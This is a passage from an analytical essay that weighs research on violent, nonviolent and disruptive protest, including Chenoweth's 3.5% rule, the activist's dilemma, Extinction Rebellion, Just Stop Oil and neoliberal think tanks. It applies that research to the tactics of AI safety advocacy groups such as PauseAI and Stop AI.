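In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no government has withstood a movement that involved 3.5% of the population at its peak. Activists now call this the 3.5% rule, and one organiser told Harvard Magazine that it had become "kind of a golden rule" among them.

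The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions. Chenoweth (2020) reports in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that the uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei as an exception. Reaching the threshold isn't necessary for success either, because most successful nonviolent movements never did.

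Chenoweth calls the 3.5% figure a description of past movements and warns that aiming for it without building wider public support does not guarantee success. A turnout that large may also be partly a result of a movement already winning, because people join when a government looks likely to fall. Organisers who drew the same crowd against a secure government might not get the same result.

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimated that the 2025 "No Kings" protests against President Trump, among the largest in the country's history, drew 2 million to 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of the population (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025). The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco drew about 200. But the rule is about forcing out a government, and changing one law can take much less. For example, the Senate removed the proposed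 moratorium on state AI laws without millions of people protesting.

### Fewer victories since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when 65% succeeded. Since 2010, fewer than 34% have succeeded, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. The gap between the two has stayed at about 25 percentage points.

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline mainly to changes in the movements themselves. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on street demonstrations, which are easy to call through social media, and less on strikes and other noncooperation, which hurt a government more. More than half of nonviolent movements had a violent fringe in the 2010s, up from about a third in earlier decades. Chenoweth thinks these fringes made defeat more likely.

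At the time, Chenoweth gave less weight to the idea that governments had become harder to overthrow, pointing out that observers often call a ruler unshakeable until he falls. By 2025 Chenoweth put more emphasis on what governments had learned. They train soldiers not to sympathise with crowds, purge officers of doubtful loyalty and bring in outsiders to do the shooting, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops. They also share intelligence and methods with each other. As a result, security forces defect less often.

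Harvard Magazine was still using the 34% figure in July 2025, but Chenoweth's own Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard puts the defeat rate for mass movements demanding democracy at about 90% since 2010. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the lab is counting a narrower group of movements or requiring more than the fall of a ruler. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue that nonviolent campaigns still outperform violent ones, and that judging a movement by whether it removes a leader in a single attempt hides real gains. Both work for organisations that promote nonviolent action, so they have a stake in the answer, but a measure with a one-year deadline could well miss longer-term gains.

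How well each method works also depends on the period. Armed resistance was more successful during the Cold War, according to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, while unarmed resistance did better in the 1990s and 2000s. During the Cold War, the superpowers armed and financed dozens of rebel groups, and that support mostly ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. An average over a whole century includes conditions that no longer exist, so it is a poor forecast for any campaign starting now.

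### Did nonviolence cause the victories?

Movements choose whether to use violence, so comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns is not a randomised experiment. Organisers may choose peaceful methods when they expect them to work, and take up arms when a government seems too brutal for peaceful methods to succeed. If so, violent campaigns face the hardest conditions and would often have failed whatever methods they used.

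Even if renouncing violence made no difference, nonviolent campaigns could succeed more often because they face weak governments more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that movements beat weak governments 70% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, whatever their tactics. If 70% of nonviolent campaigns and 27% of violent ones face weak governments, nonviolent campaigns succeed 52% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) and violent ones 26% of the time. Those are almost exactly the rates that Stephan and Chenoweth found.

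The way campaigns are classified could also make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Suppose a government crushes a peaceful uprising, and the survivors take up arms and lose. Because a campaign with a significant amount of violence is classified as violent, this one may count as a failure of violence even though peaceful protest failed first.

Chenoweth replies that nonviolent movements do not arise or win mainly where governments are weak. Most governments use force against any mass movement that threatens them, and Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after accounting for the type of government, its repression and its military strength. This is a fair reply to the simplest version of the objection, but organisers may choose their methods using knowledge that no dataset contains, such as whether the local garrison is loyal.

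The statistical evidence is also weaker than its fame suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models. The effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them. The book had significance markers beside those three estimates, but according to a footnote, they meant that nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together.

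One of the fullest models, limited to the 134 campaigns with complete information, implies that nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from roughly 0.9 (slightly harmful) to 7.4. Dworschak added simulated failures to this model to represent peaceful campaigns that historians may have overlooked. One extra failure was usually enough to make the result statistically insignificant, even by a lenient threshold. The result was already close to that threshold, so this mainly shows that the estimate is fragile.

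The data may be missing failed nonviolent campaigns. A war that kills thousands gets into the records even if the rebels lose, but a peaceful movement that the police break up in its first week may leave little trace. Dworschak cites Fabrice Lehoucq, who identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought the data should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but noted that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

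Missing cases alone probably can't explain the difference in raw success rates. Chenoweth and Schock's study of armed flanks listed 106 nonviolent campaigns over the same years. If 53% succeeded, about 56 were victories. Adding Lehoucq's eleven missing cases lowers the rate only to about 50%. Lowering it to the violent campaigns' 26% would take about 109 missing failures, more than the number of nonviolent campaigns on the list. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a harsher test, counting half the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not prove more effective.

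Some of the models may understate the effect. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, a model that holds the number of participants constant leaves out part of the benefit. When Dworschak left participation out of the model, the estimated effect grew and held up even if more failed campaigns were missing from the data. It was still vulnerable to the selection problem, because the campaigns may have differed in ways that weren't measured.

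Crabtree and Holbein were more critical in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (April 2026). They found that some results had been misreported in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that others changed under modest and reasonable changes to the models. Chenoweth and Stephan posted a new erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables the same month. Crabtree and Holbein stress that they did not find that nonviolence backfires. They conclude that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for claiming a large advantage either way.

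### The riots inside "nonviolent" campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth's nonviolent category includes campaigns that were mainly, but not entirely, nonviolent. Chenoweth notes in a 2020 article that about 40% of them had a violent flank.

Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued in 2018 that researchers were overlooking a middle category they called unarmed collective violence, in which crowds throw stones or petrol bombs but do not form an army. They studied 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Their main example is the Egyptian revolution of 2011, which is often remembered for the peaceful crowds in Tahrir Square, although protesters also attacked police stations across the country. Kadivar and Ketchley argue that these attacks helped leave the government without a usable police force.

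Alexei Anisin went further in 2020, arguing that the data omitted both failed nonviolent revolutions and successful violent ones. When he added cases and separated campaigns that used unarmed violence from those that did not, strictly nonviolent campaigns no longer had the best record.

The selection problem applies to these findings too. Riots may break out because a government is already losing control, and so accompany its fall without causing it. Chenoweth responds that movements that mix in street fighting or attacks on opponents tend to do worse than disciplined ones, but that comparison has the same weakness, and the earlier evidence on armed flanks was statistically uncertain.

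The dispute changes what the 53% and 26% success rates can mean for a movement like AI safety. They compare mostly unarmed mass movements with insurgencies, and nobody is proposing an insurgency against AI companies. Advocates worry about arson, sabotage or an attack on an individual. A campaign that included some of that violence could still have counted as nonviolent in the data if the rest of it was large and peaceful.

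### Violent protest and American voters

Studies of the United States come closer to the situation AI safety advocates face, because the people who decide are voters and elected officials.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6% to 2.5% towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Nonviolent protest also led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, the discussion turned to crime and disorder.

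Places that had riots differed in other ways from places that didn't, so Wasow looked for something that affected rioting by chance. He used rainfall in April 1968, when the assassination of Martin Luther King set off riots in more than a hundred cities, because people are less likely to riot in the rain. If rain that month affected the November election only by preventing riots, then comparing the vote in wetter and drier counties shows the riots' effect. Wasow estimated that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. Richard Nixon beat Hubert Humphrey by less than one percentage point in the national popular vote, and Wasow concluded that the riots had probably tipped the election.

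The design handles the selection problem much better than a comparison of campaigns does, but it assumes that rain affected the vote only through its effect on violent protest. Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same weather, so hundreds of counties under one storm are closer to one observation than to hundreds, and they may share political trends. Because Wasow's estimate has a wide range, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

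Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which began when a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. More than 50 people died. They compared a vote held in the city about a month later with earlier votes on similar ballot measures. Support for spending on public schools had risen, probably because the riot had brought new voters, both Black and white, into politics. The change was still visible more than a decade later.

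The two results can both be right. Enos, Kaufman and Sands measured local votes in a liberal city where many residents shared the rioters' anger at the police, while Wasow measured a national contest in which a large white majority watched the riots from a distance. A riot could bring sympathetic neighbours to the polls and frighten everyone else. AI safety has no city where many people share a long-standing grievance and could be moved to register to vote, so its audience looks more like the one Wasow studied. However, no organisation chose these riots as a tactic, and voters might judge a planned attack more harshly than an outburst after an assassination or an acquittal.

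In a 2018 experiment, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who later ran the radical flank experiments on animal rights and climate, tested reactions to violence more directly. They asked 800 people to read about clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. Readers also became more supportive of the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists did little to worsen readers' opinion of them, apparently because it was already so low.

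So the penalty for violence may be greatest for groups with a good reputation to lose, and their opponents may benefit. AI safety advocates who have spent years cultivating a sober image would be vulnerable to both effects. But the experiment measured opinions immediately after people read about a single event, so it can't show how long the damage lasts or whether it changes votes.

### From toppling rulers to regulating companies

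Most of the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied sought to remove a ruler or free a territory, whereas AI safety advocates mostly want the existing government to regulate an industry. They can vote, sue, lobby and stand for office, which many of the campaigns in the data could not do. They can also win gradually, with a testing requirement one year and a licensing law later. A measure of success based on whether governments fall would miss most of these gains.

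Participation is the mechanism that applies best to AI safety, since violence would probably drive away the officials and company employees the movement needs. Employees who resign, report dangers or refuse to work on a project are roughly equivalent to defectors. Harvard Magazine describes recent research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking, which found that carefully chosen pressure on elites can set off a cascade of defections even when few people take part. This finding is encouraging for a small movement, but it comes from struggles against governments and nobody has tested it on technology companies.

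AI protesters may gain less from their restraint than civil rights marchers did. In Wasow's study, nonviolent protest had the most influence when police or vigilantes attacked it. Police who calmly arrest a few people in a San Francisco doorway are unlikely to provoke the kind of outrage those attacks did.

Advocates who renounce violence are probably giving up very little, even if the two-to-one ratio is wrong. In the earlier contest model, restraint put a movement at a disadvantage only if *a* was below 1. For violence, the American evidence mostly suggests that *a* is above 1, with Los Angeles as the exception. Even on the sceptical reading of the campaign data, in which violent and nonviolent campaigns do about equally well, *a* would be near 1.

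This evidence does not extend to the advocates' other limits. Stephan and Chenoweth define nonviolent struggle as activity outside normal political channels, and explicitly distinguish it from lobbying, electioneering and legislating. Their data do not record whether campaigns told the truth or took money from partisan donors. A movement could spread false rumours about a dictator and still count as nonviolent. The 53% figure is therefore not evidence for honesty or against super PACs.

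Anyone studying those limits would face another form of the selection problem. Organisations that already have access to officials have more to lose from breaking rules, so they tend to be restrained, and their access also helps them win. Groups that officials won't meet have less to lose and more reason to try something drastic. If MIRI or the Center for AI Safety achieves more than Stop AI, restraint may be part of the reason, but so may money, contacts and easier demands. A useful comparison would need groups with similar access and aims but different tactics, or a chance event, like Wasow's rain, that changed the tactics and nothing else.

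The campaign data also provide little support for advocates who want to avoid disruption. Stephan and Chenoweth warn against confusing nonviolence with passivity, and the methods they studied include strikes, boycotts and mass refusal to obey. Most participants in such campaigns did not object to violence on principle, and many of the campaigns were highly disruptive.

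## Does giving up disruption cost a movement attention?

A campaign can renounce violence and still block roads, occupy offices or stop a tennis match. PauseAI gives up most of these tactics too, because it forbids its members to break the law. Reporters have little reason to cover a few dozen people standing lawfully on a pavement, so the rule probably reduces PauseAI's publicity. But the protests that win the most attention often lose the protesters approval, a problem psychologists call the activist's dilemma.

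### Noticed but disliked

According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the research began after protesters on the Berkeley campus blocked the psychologist Matthew Feinberg's path. Feinberg supported their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them afterwards. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) then tested how other people react, in six experiments. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*.

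Participants learned about either a moderate protest or an extreme one, meaning one that people see as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. In the extreme versions, activists blocked a highway or the entrance to an abortion clinic, vandalised property, or delayed carloads of Donald Trump's supporters on their way to a campaign event. The causes included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, and opposition to abortion and to Trump.

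In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. Their own politics made little difference. Liberals supported the anti-Trump protesters less when they caused the traffic jam, and conservatives supported the anti-abortion protesters less when they blocked the clinic. Feinberg told Dolan that the extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump.

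Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff attribute the loss of support to weaker identification, the sense of belonging with the protesters. In their last three experiments, people who saw an extreme protest thought it more immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and supported it less. It is plausible that each reaction led to the next, but people may also judge a protest immoral because they already dislike the protesters.

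In a survey of 121 activists reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and on the whole they thought it would increase popular support. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* adds that the activists who believed most strongly in extreme tactics as a way to raise awareness did not expect them to win converts. Some activists therefore seem to choose these tactics for the attention, knowing they may not win people over.

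James Ozden of Social Change Lab objects, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, that the experiments leave out the main advantage of disruption, which is that far more people hear about a blockade than about a march. In the experiments, every participant hears about the protest. To use invented numbers, if a march wins over 2% of the 100,000 people who hear of it, and a blockade wins over 0.5% of a million, the march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade gains 5,000.

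His objection works only if the blockade wins over more people than it repels. If it loses 0.5% of its audience instead, the extra coverage leaves the movement with 5,000 fewer supporters. Comparing a moderate protest with an extreme one can't show whether a protest gains or loses support, because people might like the extreme protest less and still view the movement more favourably than if they had heard nothing. The evidence described earlier is mixed. Extreme protests reduced support for climate policies in the French experiment, but support for such policies did not fall in Britain during the week Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25.

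### Disruption with a constructive purpose

Other psychologists have found that disruption can persuade the people who most oppose a change. In *Disrupting the System Constructively*, Shuman, Saguy and colleagues (2021) studied 3,650 people in four settings where a disadvantaged group wanted concessions from an advantaged one. Among resistant members of the advantaged group, nonviolent protest that broke laws or social norms raised support for concessions more than lawful protest, violent protest or inaction did.

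The proposed explanation is constructive disruption, in which a protest causes enough trouble to demand a response but onlookers still believe that the protesters want to improve things rather than do harm. The researchers who proposed it found in one study that people who saw a real, ongoing protest as constructively disruptive were more supportive of the disadvantaged group.

*When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a later review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, tries to reconcile these results with the activist's dilemma. It suggests that lawful protest works best for getting sympathisers to join in, while disruption works better for getting opponents to accept a change of policy. If so, a movement could lose popularity and still get closer to a law. But this doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff usually found lower support for the cause as well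 as for the protesters, whatever people had thought beforehand.

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the 2023 Israeli protests against a plan to change the courts, which stayed nonviolent but became more disruptive, with roadblocks, strikes and "days of disruption". Shuman, Cohen-Eick and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Disruptive Protests*, surveyed 1,004 Israelis four times. As disruption increased, weak opponents of the protests became more willing to support negotiation and compromise, though strong opponents did not. Sympathisers also reported taking part more often. The political crisis was developing at the same time, so disruption may not have caused all of this. The findings also may not carry over to AI safety advocacy, because these were huge protests by people defending their own system of government.

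A handful of people blocking OpenAI's doors would find it harder to look both disruptive and constructive, because they can't cause much disruption and passers-by may not know what they want. A specific request that a company could grant, such as promising to pause if its rivals do, would probably seem more constructive than a demand to close down. Stanford Graduate School of Business similarly suggests that people who block traffic should carry signs explaining why the cause is urgent.

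### Extinction Rebellion gives up roadblocks

Two British climate groups have publicly given up disruption. One of them, Extinction Rebellion, became famous for bringing parts of central London to a standstill. British newspapers mentioned it more than 4,000 times in April 2019, when it was at its height, as Oscar Berglund, Colin Davis and Samuel Finnerty report in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. The next month, Britain's parliament became the first in the world to declare a climate emergency, according to Euronews (2023).

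On 1 January 2023, Extinction Rebellion (2023) announced "We quit" and said it would temporarily move away from public disruption as its main tactic. It said it was doing this because emissions were still rising after four years of protest, the authorities were criminalising dissent, and it needed numbers and allies. It would put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". According to The Conversation, it also hoped for better headlines.

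The test came that April, when more than 200 organisations supported The Big One, four days of lawful protest around Parliament. The target was 100,000 people. Organisers put the total at over 60,000, but an estimate in Waging Nonviolence (2023) put the biggest march alone at 60,000 to 90,000, which would make it plausible that the protest met its target. On either count, it was one of the largest climate protests Britain had seen.

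Restraint brought in some new people. Saunders, Doherty and colleagues surveyed 611 participants for *Who Participated in the Big One?* (2024) and found that 18% were at their first climate demonstration. But the turnout appeared less broad than the alliance's formal membership. Two-thirds of participants had been to an Extinction Rebellion protest before, and only 5% said that Greenpeace had mobilised them, compared with 35% for Extinction Rebellion.

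The press largely ignored the event. According to The Conversation, neither the BBC's nor Channel 4's evening news mentioned it on the Saturday, when the crowds were largest. Extinction Rebellion made two front pages over the weekend, both hostile. One was a story in the *Sun* about an early member of the group who drove a diesel car and bought fruit wrapped in plastic. A few days earlier, Just Stop Oil had stopped the World Snooker Championship by throwing orange powder paint over a table. Waging Nonviolence found that the snooker protest drew about as much interest on Google as the four-day event.

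Part of that difference had other causes. Extinction Rebellion had lost momentum when the pandemic began, and its press mentions had been declining since 2021, well before it changed tactics. The Big One briefly increased those mentions. A better comparison is with a protest a month later, when 6,000 people blocked a major road in the Netherlands under the Extinction Rebellion name. Waging Nonviolence reports that the British media covered it heavily, although it drew at most a tenth as many people as the Big One in London.

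The government did not respond to The Big One's demands. It later passed the Public Order Act, which restricted protest further, though it had planned the law before the protest. Surveys show that public worry about climate change was high before and after the protest. No published poll seems to have tracked Extinction Rebellion's popularity before and after its move away from disruption, so nobody knows whether the change made people like it more.

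Nearly two-thirds of the group's members who were surveyed thought The Big One had done little or nothing to persuade the government to take climate change seriously. In the previous year 32% had taken nonviolent direct action, and 53% said they would in the next. One of the group's coordinators told Waging Nonviolence, "We were ignored, so now we have the moral license for disruption." Even so, the group did not plan to resume disrupting the general public, and preferred more specific targets.

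### Just Stop Oil declares victory

Just Stop Oil began in 2022 with a narrower demand, that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and interrupted Wimbledon. On 27 March 2025 the group announced that it would end direct action after one last gathering in April. In its statement, printed in full in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said that the government had adopted its first demand and called itself "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history".

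Berglund told Sky News that policing and unpopularity may have had more to do with the decision, according to Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest*. In July 2024 a court had sentenced five of the group's activists to four or five years in prison, and only about one in six British people viewed the group favourably.

Its publicity had been enormous. Berglund and colleagues found that it received far more press coverage between 2022 and 2025 than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In July 2023, 427 newspaper sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157. (Davis and Finnerty have belonged to other civil disobedience groups, though not to this one.)

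In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 7% could say roughly what it wanted. Many articles were about the nuisance its protests caused, and the *Daily Mail* called the activists "eco-zealots" in almost a third of its stories about them. Most articles in a sample from April 2022 quoted the activists. By June 2023, that proportion had halved, and more articles quoted angry members of the public.

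Just Stop Oil drew more attention to the obscure question of drilling licences. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a similar rise in coverage of the group. The two main parties were also arguing about licences that summer, which would have produced many articles anyway. The attention did not win people over at first. In May 2023 more people supported than opposed a ban on new licences, but by July more opposed it. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change, and Berglund and colleagues think these voters were following the Conservative government, which was presenting new drilling as a matter of energy security. By February 2025 opinion had returned to about where it started.

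The policy changed when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Labour had already opposed new licences, and Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether either party would have taken a different position without the protests. Worry about climate change hardly changed during the campaign. Overall, they judge that Just Stop Oil was neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion.

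Just Stop Oil's disruption may have harmed the right to protest. In 2023, only 29% of the public thought prison was the right punishment for nonviolent disruption such as blocking a road. But in a 2024 poll, a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. Ministers had also cited the group to justify tougher laws.

The effect of Just Stop Oil's decision to stop is hard to isolate because the law was changing too. In August 2026, Buller (2026) asked in *Don't say climate change* where the climate movement was while fires burned in France, Spain and England. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Where Are the Climate Protests?* that the civil liberties group Liberty blamed new restrictions, including a ban on "cumulative disruption". Climate protest had become less visible, but giving up disruption by choice was only one possible cause.

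Just Stop Oil resumed disruption on 2 September 2026, when it blocked a road outside Parliament in its first protest in 17 months, according to Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months*. It had stopped because it believed it had won, a reason that holds only while the victory seems safe. Both groups' restraint was prudential, and both reconsidered it when circumstances changed.

### What AI protesters give up

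AI protests are far smaller than The Big One. Transformer put attendance at the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026 at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Britain's largest AI protest, held in London a month earlier, was also nowhere near The Big One's size. The Big One could not get onto the evening news with 60,000 lawful marchers, so the organisers of a lawful AI march of 200 can't expect its size to get it there.

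Stop AI's blockades have involved even fewer people. Its best-known action led to three arrests outside OpenAI in February 2025. Disruption gives such a small group a chance of coverage it would not otherwise get, and arrests can bring more when the cases reach court, as the sentencing of Just Stop Oil's members did. The hunger strikes of 2025 also sought attention, but through lawful persistence. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind, told Transformer that the attention such protests received in the media and online was a sign of public support. Attention alone doesn't show support, as Just Stop Oil's ratings show. Nobody appears to have measured whether any AI protest, lawful or not, changed opinion or policy.

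The lawful campaigns have at least one visible result, the statement on extinction that ControlAI got British MPs and Lords to sign. The statement does not change the law, but Stop AI's blockades have not visibly produced anything comparable. Lawful campaigners also reached people who had never seen a protest through Yudkowsky's article in TIME, MIRI's book and the cinema advertisement, though these methods require money or famous advocates.

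Disruption is most useful when few people have heard of a problem. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, was unpopular and said its own direct action had failed. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress on the issue. Hardly anyone had been discussing insulation, whereas Just Stop Oil could do little to raise awareness of climate change because almost everyone already knew about it.

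Whether a blockade gains a movement support can depend on how many people already know about the danger. Suppose that 10% of people who first learn of the danger from a blockade become supporters, and that the blockade puts off 3% of everyone who hears about it. If only 20% of the public already know, then for every 100 people the blockade reaches, 80 learn of the danger, and the movement gains eight supporters and loses three. If 90% already know, it gains one and loses three. With these invented figures, the blockade loses more supporters than it gains once more than 70% of the public know.

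AI has been moving towards the second case. In a recent NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. In Britain, 72% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Public concern has grown while nearly all AI protest has been small and lawful. PauseAI therefore probably lost more useful attention by ruling out law-breaking in 2023, when it was founded, than it does now.

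*Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) reports advice that a little-known movement might begin with extreme action to get noticed, then become more moderate to build support. The AI safety movement has mostly done the reverse, starting with quiet meetings and turning to protest as the public became worried. By this reasoning, the best time for blockades may already have passed. But starting with blockades would have been risky too, because a first impression of AI safety advocates as people who block doors might have been hard to change.

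People can worry about AI without knowing what safety advocates want. Extinction still comes last among the public's worries about AI, and proposals such as an international halt or mandatory testing are probably as obscure to most voters as drilling licences were in early 2023. Giving up disruption may still lose those proposals some attention. But after more than a year of Just Stop Oil's protests, only 7% of people could describe what the group wanted, which suggests that a blockade is a poor way to explain such proposals.

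## Did libertarian think tanks lose by staying out of politics?

In the 1940s, most educated people considered the proposals of free-market economists obsolete. The economists chose to stay out of elections and lobbying, and spent decades trying to change what intellectuals believed. Historians call their movement neoliberalism, and it overlaps heavily with American libertarianism. Some effective altruists have studied it as a model because its ideas eventually reached the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. A famous story from the movement's history describes a think tank that was harmed by its restraint.

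### Start with the intellectuals

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that theorists had developed socialism and intellectuals had taken it up, then persuaded the working classes to adopt it after long effort. He used "intellectuals" to mean "secondhand dealers in ideas", such as journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, along with doctors and scientists who talk about subjects outside their own. He thought they didn't need to be original or even especially intelligent, but that they decided which ideas reached everyone else. Once they accept a set of beliefs, he wrote, its spread is "almost automatic and irresistible".

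Hayek thought supporters of free markets kept making two mistakes. Conservatives tried to win over voters directly. Economists who advised governments had to seem practical to keep their access, so they avoided the bold speculation that attracts intellectuals. They did nothing to guide public opinion, which then moved until even their modest proposals became impossible. Hayek wanted thinkers who would work for a "liberal Utopia", however remote it looked, and leave the compromises to politicians.

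Hayek was therefore recommending restraint in tactics but not in demands, a combination that MIRI also chose in its 2024 strategy. He also expected extreme demands to make moderate ones more acceptable. He argued that people who assume the truth lies in the middle will find almost any socialist proposal reasonable once somebody has suggested a more extreme one. Simpson and colleagues found no such effect in their experiments, but those tested reactions over minutes, while Hayek was thinking of decades.

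His theory is hard to test. He counts nearly everyone who speaks or writes for a living as an intellectual, so any idea that becomes popular will have passed through some of them first, whether or not their support caused its success.

Hayek gave the same advice in person to Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot who had read a condensed version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in *Reader's Digest*. According to Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*, Fisher asked whether he should go into politics, and Hayek told him to reach the teachers and writers first, "and the politicians will follow."

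Two organisations put this into practice. Hayek invited 36 scholars to the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society in 1947 to discuss how to defend a free society. The group avoided propaganda and ties to any party. Fisher, who made his money from factory-farmed chickens, founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London in 1955. Its director, Ralph Harris, and its editor, Arthur Seldon, published pamphlets that were meant to follow an argument to its conclusion, whether or not any government would accept it. The IEA's 2005 edition of *The Road to Serfdom* reprints Hayek's 1949 essay and the *Reader's Digest* version of the book that had inspired Fisher.

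The IEA did not always follow its rule. Harris recalled being part of a "scorned, dismissed, heretical minority" and said the consensus against them "intimidated us, and we sometimes held back."

### Who carried the ideas into government

By 1987 the IEA had 250 major corporate supporters and had produced more than 300 publications. Fisher had started a foundation that created 36 similar institutes in 18 countries. Hayek had forecast in an essay that politicians would follow the intellectuals. Thirty years later, at a Conservative Party meeting in the late 1970s, Thatcher interrupted a colleague who was recommending a middle way, took Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* out of her briefcase, banged it on the table and declared, "This is what we believe". As prime minister from 1979, she sold off state industries and removed many controls on business.

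The boldest claim made for the IEA is that without it there would have been no Thatcher and perhaps no Reagan. Vaughan quotes this from the Atlas Network, but Fisher started that foundation, and it has an obvious interest in believing the claim.

The IEA also had help from people who did not share its restraint. In 1974 Keith Joseph, a senior Conservative who knew the IEA's work well, founded the Centre for Policy Studies with Thatcher to convert the Conservative Party. The Centre helped politicians with speeches and prepared the party for government, which the IEA would not do. It's impossible to know how much influence the IEA's pamphlets would have had without the Centre, but the IEA was able to stay out of party politics partly because the Centre was involved in it. Hayek had assumed a division of labour like this in his plan, which left the compromises to politicians. AI safety advocates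 who copied only the IEA would lack an allied group working directly with politicians.

Staying out of party politics did have an advantage, most clearly in the United States. President Carter, a Democrat, began to deregulate airlines and trucking in the late 1970s. In Hudson Institute's *Are Think Tanks Becoming Too Political?* (2012), a panel discussion transcript, former White House official Tevi Troy credits the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) with important work on deregulation in that decade. A Democratic administration would probably have been warier of the same research if it had come from an arm of the Republican Party.

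Staying out of politics did not keep the movement from becoming associated with dictatorships, however. Chilean economists trained at the University of Chicago, where Milton Friedman taught, ran economic policy for the dictator Augusto Pinochet. Vaughan, who generally admires the neoliberals' strategy, says their support for regimes like his did "incalculable reputational damage".

### The study that arrived after the vote

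The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) supported free markets but was not strictly libertarian. Business leaders founded its predecessor in 1938, and during the Second World War it began to analyse bills for members of Congress who could not keep up with them, summarising the main arguments on both sides. According to AEI's own history, 80% of senators were receiving its reports by 1956. Historian Jason Stahl's *Historicizing the Conservative Think Tank* quotes a 1962 letter in which AEI's president, William Baroody, wrote that it "does not press any particular policy position".

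In 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding for the development of a supersonic airliner. According to *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy, 2012), which draws on a book by Heritage Foundation fellow Lee Edwards, an AEI study of the plane's benefits and drawbacks reached congressional offices a few days later. Paul Weyrich, an aide to a Republican senator, called Baroody to ask why it had not come earlier. Baroody replied that AEI "didn't want to try to affect the outcome of the vote." Weyrich and another congressional aide, Edwin Feulner, could not see what other purpose such research had. In 1973 they founded Heritage to supply research before votes took place.

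The story is a less convincing example of harm from restraint than it first seems. It appears to meet the test because the contest was close, and AEI had a tactic available and a reason for refusing it. If three senators had switched sides, the vote would have been 49 to 48 in favor of the plane.

Accounts differ on what AEI did and why. InfluenceWatch cites a *New York Times* version in which the report favoured the plane and AEI withheld it until two days after the vote. In a *New Republic* version, AEI did not want "to be seen as influencing the vote". If that wording is accurate, AEI may have been protecting its reputation rather than following a principle against influencing votes. All these versions seem to come from Heritage's side of the conversation.

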